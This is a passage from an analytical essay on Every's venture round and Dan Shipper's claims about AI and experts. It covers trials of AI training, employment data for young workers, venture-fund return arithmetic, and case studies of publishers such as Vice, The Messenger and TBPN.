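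Of the documents handed in, 77% from the thought-partner group got a perfect score of 20, compared with 62% from the standard group. However, the researchers chose that measure only after finding that most documents had scored 20. Also, 55% of the thought-partner group handed in nothing, compared with 37% of the standard group. If the weaker writers were the ones who gave up, the scores would overstate the benefit of the training.

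In the other exercise, half the pairs had to follow a fixed procedure. They met on a video call, talked through a plan and had Copilot write it up from the transcript. They scored 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked scored 15.6. Twenty-six of the 97 pairs with the procedure produced no document, compared with four of the 97 others. Some couldn't connect to the call. The comparison is also flawed because all the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and the AI model that graded the documents favoured long ones. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about giving every team the same AI workflow, as a standard course for many companies might do.

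The second trial is much more encouraging for Every. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied 515 fast-growing startups in a ten-week programme. All received AI models and technical training. A random half also received case studies of how AI-native companies had reorganised their work, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The startups given the case studies found 44% more uses for AI than the others, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high.

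Every offers something similar, since its consultants also map a company's work and look for places to use AI. The trial suggests that knowing where to use AI is valuable even to people who already know how to use it. But the startups learned where to use AI from case studies, which are more like Every's articles than a consulting project that costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The revenue figure may also not describe a typical startup, because the gains were largest among the top tenth. Suppose ten startups would each earn $10,000 without the case studies. With them, nine still earn $10,000 and one earns $100,000. The average rises to $19,000, or 1.9 times what it was, although nine of the ten gained nothing. The results may also not apply to a company such as a bank, which has regulators and old software and can't rebuild its whole operation in a few weeks as a young startup can.

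Neither trial included a group that had AI but no training, so the value of a course in using AI is still uncertain. Skill does seem to matter. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. Skill at getting, filtering and checking a model's answers predicted who improved, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan recommend short training in these skills, but their result doesn't show that a workshop can teach them.

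It is also hard to tell at the end of a workshop whether anyone has learned anything. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 1,174 adults worked on a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did a follow-up exercise without one. People who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the first problem even if they made little effort, but they did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard on the first problem. An employee who leaves one of Every's sessions with a working checklist may therefore have learned a lot or very little. This matters less if the employee will always have AI available, but they will still need to notice when it is wrong.

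### Why Shipper expects more work for experts

Shipper's second claim is that customers will still pay for experts' work once AI is good at it. *After automation* argues that AI makes "the residue of human expertise" cheap. This residue is whatever experts have written down or otherwise made explicit enough to train a model on. Anyone can then produce passable code, marketing copy or analysis. But Shipper told Platformer that each new problem differs a little from the old ones, so the result is "close, but not quite there." As more people produce such work, customers learn that it isn't worth much and pay for something better, which takes an expert.

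He sees two kinds of work for these experts. The first is building systems that make other people's use of AI reliable. At OpenAI, he says, teams build tools that let any employee ask a data question and get an answer the company would stand behind. The second is attempting projects that were impossible before.

Shipper's argument has some force, but experts also keep producing work that AI can learn from. When Every turned Kate Lee's past edits into a copy-editing agent, it made part of her expertise available without her. She has moved on to harder work, as Shipper would predict. But experts can keep moving on only if new problems arise faster than AI learns to solve the old ones.

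Shipper also writes that current models contain information only about work people have already done. A model trained on past work can still combine old methods to solve a new problem. His better point is that people know what a particular customer needs today. But a company can give an agent much of that information by connecting it to messages and files, as it can with the Every Agent in Slack.

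Even if experts remain necessary, companies may need fewer of them. Suppose AI lets one editor do the work of two. A publisher with ten editors will keep all ten if it wants twice as much editing, but it needs only seven or eight if it wants 50% more. Shipper is betting that demand will grow at least as fast as productivity. Demand may grow that fast for software but not for tax returns.

### What Every's own growth can show

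Every grew from about 15 people in mid-2025 to around 30 in spring 2026 and 35 by November, while automating everything it could. Every said in a podcast episode title that it had "tripled" its headcount, which is about right counting from late 2024, when it had fewer than ten full-time employees.

This shows that a company can automate heavily and still hire. It can't show that AI creates jobs overall, partly because Every sells help with AI and gains customers as more companies worry about it. Every's headcount also doesn't reflect any jobs lost at other companies. If its recruiting client really saves 250 to 500 hours a week, that is the equivalent of six to 12 full-time jobs. The client might use the time to fill more vacancies, or it might hire fewer recruiters.

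Every also can't be compared with an identical company that didn't use AI. *AI-Native Firms*, a June 2026 paper by Kim and Koning, compared many startups. According to Buteau's summary on his blog, those built around AI had 25% fewer employees than the others. If that applied to Every, a conventional company doing the same work would have about 47 people instead of 35. Every could therefore be growing quickly even if AI reduces its need for staff. In the trial with 515 startups, those given the case studies earned much more but wanted no more employees than the rest.

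Revenue per employee is a rough measure of whether Every's own staff are becoming more productive. In September 2025 Every had about $80,000 of annual subscription revenue per employee. The estimate for November 2026 is $82,000 to $103,000, an increase of 3% to 29%. These figures exclude consulting, which some of the new staff work on, and recent hires may not have had time to bring in revenue. Still, the figures aren't evidence that each person at Every now produces several times as much value as a year ago.

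### What has happened to employment

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) studies employment in the wider economy using records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations ranked highest, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

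Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed group is now 19% lower than it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other group. That gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

This gap grew mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. One segment of Every's podcast about Shipper's essay is titled "AI layoffs are a lie." Even if that were true, AI could still be making it harder to get a first job.

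The pattern fits Shipper's argument about experts quite well. Young people lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind in textbooks and written procedures, which is close to what he calls residue. Experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. The declines were also concentrated where people mostly use AI to replace tasks rather than help with them.

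Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Exposed occupations had also started to diverge from the others before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked, so neither a slump in technology hiring nor expensive borrowing explains it well. A generally weak job market doesn't easily explain it either, because young people gained jobs in the less exposed occupations.

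The Danish study gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI is directly replacing beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut young staff any more than other workplaces. If AI were directly replacing beginners, the decline should be larger where people use it more. Employers without AI may have hired fewer beginners because they expected to need fewer soon. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since.

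Neither the American nor the Danish study finds that AI has reduced total employment, which is consistent with Shipper's optimism. But the figures for young workers are a problem for his argument, even if AI is only partly responsible for them. People usually become experts by doing routine paid work while they learn. If AI does that work more cheaply, a company has little reason to train beginners, and the experts Shipper expects everyone to need will become harder to find.

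## Why venture-backed media companies have failed and how Every differs

Even if Shipper is right that companies will keep needing experts and help with AI, Every could do good business for years and still disappoint its new investors. When Garfinkle suggested that venture capital usually doesn't work out for media companies, Shipper laughed and said, "It works out never, actually."

The two news reports on the round take different views of this. Garfinkle agrees with Shipper and cites the spectacular failures of The Messenger, Vice, Ozy Media and Quibi. Stanciuc mentions the poor record in one sentence and puts more weight on the growing demand for help with AI at work. Both quote only Shipper, so neither offers an outside investor's or a customer's opinion of the deal.

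### What a venture fund needs from Every

A venture fund raises money from institutions such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys shares in young companies. It usually has about ten years to sell the shares and hand back the proceeds. Most of the companies return little, so a few have to make up for the rest.

Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 startups, and its backers hope to triple their money. Ten startups fail, six return what the fund put in, and three return three times as much. Those 19 bring in $75 million. To reach $300 million, the last one has to bring in $225 million, or 45 times the fund's investment. Even if it returns ten times the investment, the fund ends up with only $125 million before fees. A venture investor may therefore turn down a company that will probably double in value and choose one that will probably fail but could become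 enormous.

Every's new investors own about 15.9% of the company. If it issues no more shares, their return multiple will be the sale price divided by $110 million.

| Sale price | Investors receive | Multiple of their $17.5 million | Yearly return if the sale comes after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $23.9 million | 1.4 | 4.5% |
| $330 million | $52.5 million | 3 | 17% |
| $1.1 billion | $175 million | 10 | 39% |

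A sale at $150 million would return 4.5% a year, which is poor for such a risky investment, even though the sale would look like a success for a newsletter company. The sale prices in the table rise if Every raises more money. If later investors end up with 30% of the company, a tenfold return requires a sale at about $1.6 billion.

Every would need about 382,000 subscribers paying $288 a year to reach a price of $1.1 billion at ten times subscription revenue. That is nearly three times the number of people who now get its free newsletter.

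### The Messenger

Jimmy Finkelstein sold the political news site The Hill for $130 million in 2021. Two years later he launched The Messenger, a general news site, with $50 million. CJR's *Shoot The Messenger* (2024) reports that the site launched with 175 journalists in New York, Washington and Los Angeles. The company hired 300 people within a few months, at above-market pay.

The Messenger closed after eight months and gave its staff no severance pay. Axios' *The Messenger is shutting down* (2024) reported revenue of about $3 million for 2023, or $10,000 for each person hired. The company had projected $100 million for 2024. It lost about $38 million in 2023 and had $1.8 million left at the end of the year, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a New York Times report.

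Costs are a problem for any news publisher because it has to keep paying for new stories, however many people read those already published. Covering more subjects takes more reporters. A software company also has to pay engineers, but it can sell the same program for years.

The Messenger's revenue was a bigger problem. The site mostly sold automated advertising, which pays by the number of views. In his last memo to staff, Finkelstein wrote that the site had 88 million page views in November 2023. At that monthly traffic, it would have needed about $95 per thousand page views to earn $100 million in a year, and automated ads usually bring a publisher only a few dollars per thousand.

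The Messenger also depended on other companies' platforms to find readers. Finkelstein had used the same methods at The Hill, which published a story on anything likely to spread on social media, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Messenger Shuts Down*. By 2023 the social networks had largely stopped sending readers to news sites, and advertisers could reach specific audiences directly through Meta. Talking Points Memo calls the model "completely, positively dead" and says everyone in the industry already knew it. The Messenger's investors therefore lost their money on a business model whose flaws they could have discovered beforehand.

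### Vice

Vice had a real business. It began in 1994 as a Canadian magazine and expanded into video and television for young adults. In 2012 it reportedly made a profit of $40 million on revenue of $175 million. A year later 21st Century Fox bought 5% of it for $70 million, valuing it at $1.4 billion, eight times its 2012 revenue. Disney and others then invested at higher valuations, and in 2017 the private equity firm TPG invested $450 million at a valuation of $5.7 billion. Vice raised more than $1.6 billion in total, according to Axios' *Vice Media files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* (2023).

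Vice then stopped growing. Its revenue was reportedly $600 million to $650 million in 2018 and $600 million in 2022. That is a lot for a publisher, but TPG could profit only if someone later paid more than $5.7 billion for the company, and nobody would pay that with revenue flat.

Vice instead took on $250 million of debt in 2019 and bought Refinery29, a digital brand aimed at women, for $400 million. By the time Vice filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, one lender, Fortress, had claims of about $475 million, according to Fortune (2023). IBC put the final sale price at $350 million, 6% of the peak valuation. The lenders were the buyers, and because they ranked ahead of shareholders, the shareholders were wiped out. Disney had already written off its $400 million investment in 2019, according to Michigan Public (2023).

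Management was partly to blame for Vice's loss of value. Co-founder Shane Smith stepped down as chief executive after sexual harassment complaints at the company became public, and his successor laid off a tenth of the staff. But other publishers lost much of their value too. In early 2023, Vox Media raised money at a reported valuation of $500 million, less than its annual revenue and less than half its 2015 valuation. BuzzFeed's market value was under $100 million, although its revenue the year before was more than $400 million.

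These prices should concern Every's investors. If buyers valued Every at the same multiple of revenue as Vox Media, Every would need more than $1.1 billion in annual revenue to give those investors a tenfold return.

The other two companies on Garfinkle's list are weaker evidence about media as an investment. Ozy Media deceived its backers. One of its executives posed as a YouTube manager on a call with Goldman Sachs, which was considering an investment. A jury convicted the founder, Carlos Watson, of fraud in 2024, and President Trump commuted his sentence the next year. Quibi was closer to a Hollywood studio than to a publisher like Every. It raised about $1.75 billion to make short, expensive shows for phones and announced its closure six months after launching, because too few people wanted the shows.

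### Publishers that sold for a good price

"Never" is an exaggeration, since several publishers have sold for more than their investors paid.

| Company | Money raised | Last valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Messenger | $50 million | Not public | Closed in 2024 |
| Vice | Over $1.6 billion | $5.7 billion | Sold to its lenders for $350 million in 2023 |
| The Athletic | About $140 million | About $500 million | Sold to the New York Times for $550 million in 2022 |
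| The Free Press | About $15 million | About $100 million | Sold to Paramount for a reported $150 million in 2025 |
| TBPN | None from outside investors | None | Sold to OpenAI for a reported "low hundreds of millions" in 2026 |

The Athletic, a subscription sports news site, was a good investment for those who bought shares early and cheaply. The last investors paid close to the final sale price and gained only about 10% in two years.

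The Free Press, an opinion and news site founded by Bari Weiss, is the closest match for Every in price. Its investors made about 50% in roughly a year, which is excellent for such a short time but would have been far too little to make up for a venture fund's failures. The Free Press had about 170,000 paying subscribers when Paramount bought it, 17 times as many as Every has now.

TBPN, which streams a three-hour talk show every weekday, is the most tempting comparison because it is a media company about technology and its buyer, OpenAI, is an AI lab. Shontell (2026), in *3 reasons OpenAI buying daily tech show TBPN for hundreds of millions*, reported that TBPN's revenue was about $5 million in 2025, in the same range as Every's estimated revenue now. If the price was $200 million, OpenAI paid about 40 times TBPN's 2025 revenue.

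Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that TBPN's advertising business would wind down and that TBPN would report to OpenAI's head of global affairs, so OpenAI was not paying for the advertising income. The forecasts for 2026 therefore matter less, though they differ widely. Axios gave a target of $15 million and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires tech industry podcast company TBPN* (2026) gave more than $30 million, both citing the Wall Street Journal. Shontell suggests that OpenAI wanted a way to reach the public and improve its image, and perhaps the hosts' skills as communicators. Investors had just valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so $200 million was about 0.02% of the company.

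TBPN had no outside investors and was already profitable when it was sold, so its sale isn't evidence that venture capital works for media. The sale also gives Every's investors little reason to expect a tenfold return. If Every sold for $200 million to $300 million, they would get back 1.8 to 2.7 times their money.

Such a sale would probably also ruin Every's model reviews. Readers would trust a reviewer owned by an AI company no more than they trust the company's own rankings. Axios wondered whether OpenAI's competitors would still give TBPN interviews. Those competitors would have more reason to keep unreleased models away from OpenAI's staff than to refuse interviews.

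The last two sales in the table depended heavily on particular people. Weiss became editor in chief of CBS News when Paramount bought The Free Press, and TBPN's audience tunes in for its two hosts. This dependence is another reason media companies rarely become very large, since readers often follow a writer more than a publication, and a writer can leave. Every had this problem when Nathan Baschez left in 2023.

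Newpress, a network of YouTube journalists, has tried to deal with this by paying each of them a salary and a share of revenue. It had 10 million subscribers across four channels when it raised $12 million, according to Press Publish's *Johnny and Iz Harris' $12M Plan to Reinvent News* (2026). About 8 million of those subscribers followed Johnny Harris.

### Whether software makes Every a different kind of company

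Every's best argument that it can avoid these failures is that it also sells software. Buyers usually pay more for a software company than for a media company with the same revenue, because software customers tend to keep renewing and each additional customer costs little to serve.

How much this helps Every depends on what its subscribers are paying for. Suppose it has $3 million in subscription revenue and $1.5 million from other sources, and a buyer pays ten times revenue for software and one times revenue for everything else. Every is worth $31.5 million if the buyer counts all the subscription revenue as software, but $13.5 million if only a third counts. Every doesn't say how much the writing and the apps each contribute, and the shorter list of apps on its plans page makes the higher figure harder to defend. Both figures are far below $110 million, so the investors are counting on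 a lot of growth.

Every's investors have a second way to earn a return that Vice's didn't have, because a software spin-out such as Lex could become very large even if Every doesn't. Good Start Labs, the other spin-out, sells training data from games to AI labs, according to TBPN Digest's *Dan Shipper spins out Good Start Labs from Every* (2025). If Every kept 20% of a spin-out that sold for $1 billion, the new investors' share of the proceeds would be about $32 million, or 1.8 times their investment. But Every may own less than 20%, because its stake shrinks each time a spin-out raises money from its own investors.

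### What a small staff changes

Every's small staff is a more solid difference. It has 35 people and an estimated $3.9 million to $5.4 million in annual revenue, or about $110,000 to $155,000 per person, more than ten times The Messenger's figure. Every also loses less when it makes a mistake. Plus One turned out badly, but it had taken only a few months of a small team's time.

Shipper sees this as AI's main change to media. He told Platformer that the New York Times could add games, cooking and The Athletic to its subscription only after 150 years and at a large scale. Every, he said, can build a similar bundle "much earlier and more quickly, with less money." He is right that the products cost less to build, but that doesn't make it cheaper to find customers. The Times could offer each new product to millions of existing subscribers, while Every has about 10,000.

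The new money could also weaken this advantage. Assuming again that each employee costs $200,000 a year, a staff of 35 costs $7 million, and Every loses between $1.6 million and $3.1 million a year. At that rate, $17.5 million would last more than five years. If Every doubled its staff to sell team subscriptions and revenue didn't grow, the money would last about two years. The Messenger's trouble began that way, with hiring for revenue it expected later. Every is at least hiring for a product that some companies have shown they want by paying for its consulting.

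### Whether a friendly investor helps

Jesse Beyroutey has known Shipper since college and understands the business, so he is less likely than a stranger to panic after a bad quarter or to demand that Every drop the newsletter. That matters because Every's projects often look odd at first.

But most of the money Beyroutey invests belongs to his fund's backers, who will eventually want it back, so he can't wait indefinitely because he likes the founder. Signal's *Investing Profile* appears to put his fund at $160 million and his usual investments at no more than $5 million. If those figures are right and still current, and IA Ventures supplied $10 million of this round, Every would be an unusually large investment, at about 6% of the fund. The fund could absorb a total loss. A tenfold return would bring in $100 million, enough to repay most of the fund, so Beyroutey has a strong reason to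 prefer that outcome to a comfortable sale at $150 million.

Friendship can also make an investor slower to object. A friend who thought Every was hiring too fast might wait two board meetings longer than an outsider to say so.

Investors without a ten-year deadline may suit a publisher better. Emerson Collective and Glick Family Investments led Newpress's round, and neither is a conventional venture fund. Other publishers hope to go public. Tani and Goswami (2026) reported in *Daily Wire, under pressure, seeks strategic investors, targets IPO* that the Daily Wire, a conservative media company, was in talks in June to raise at least $100 million and aimed to list on the stock market in a few years. A listing lets investors sell their shares without finding a buyer for the whole company, but Every is much too small to list.

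### What founder control protects and what it costs

If Shipper's control is as complete as he says, it protects the writing well. Investors who need a very large return may push a publisher to chase traffic, cut slower and more careful work, or avoid giving an important partner a bad review. Shipper could refuse all of this, and could also turn down a $300 million offer from an AI lab even if everyone else wanted to sell.

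The same power could leave the investors stuck with a poor return. Mascarenhas's *Why One Startup Is Telling Investors Not to Wire the Money* described Every in 2025 as an extreme case of "seed-strapping", which means raising one small round and then living on sales. Shipper might decide he prefers to run Every that way. Suppose Every earned a steady $2 million a year in profit and paid all of it to shareholders. Shipper and his staff might be happy with such a company, but the new investors would receive about $318,000 a year and need 55 years to get their money back.

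The investors could do little about it. Their shares have no public market, and a private buyer would want a steep discount on a minority stake in a company that might never be sold. Courts will hear claims that a founder cheated shareholders, but they rarely overrule an honest decision to grow slowly. Some preferred shares let investors demand their money back after a set number of years, but that right is worth little once the company has spent the money. The liquidation preference pays out only if the company is sold, which Shipper might be able to prevent.

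Control does not guarantee good decisions either. Smith kept voting control of Vice while it raised money at ever higher valuations, bought Refinery29 and borrowed heavily. He gave it up in 2021, after an attempt to take Vice public failed and the company needed another $85 million. By then Vice had lost most of its value, so investors gained power too late for it to help them.

Smith's case also shows how a founder can lose control without being outvoted. Shipper can keep making all the decisions as long as Every can pay its bills. If Every spends the $17.5 million before the team subscription earns enough to replace that money, he will have to raise more, and the next investor may ask for control in return.
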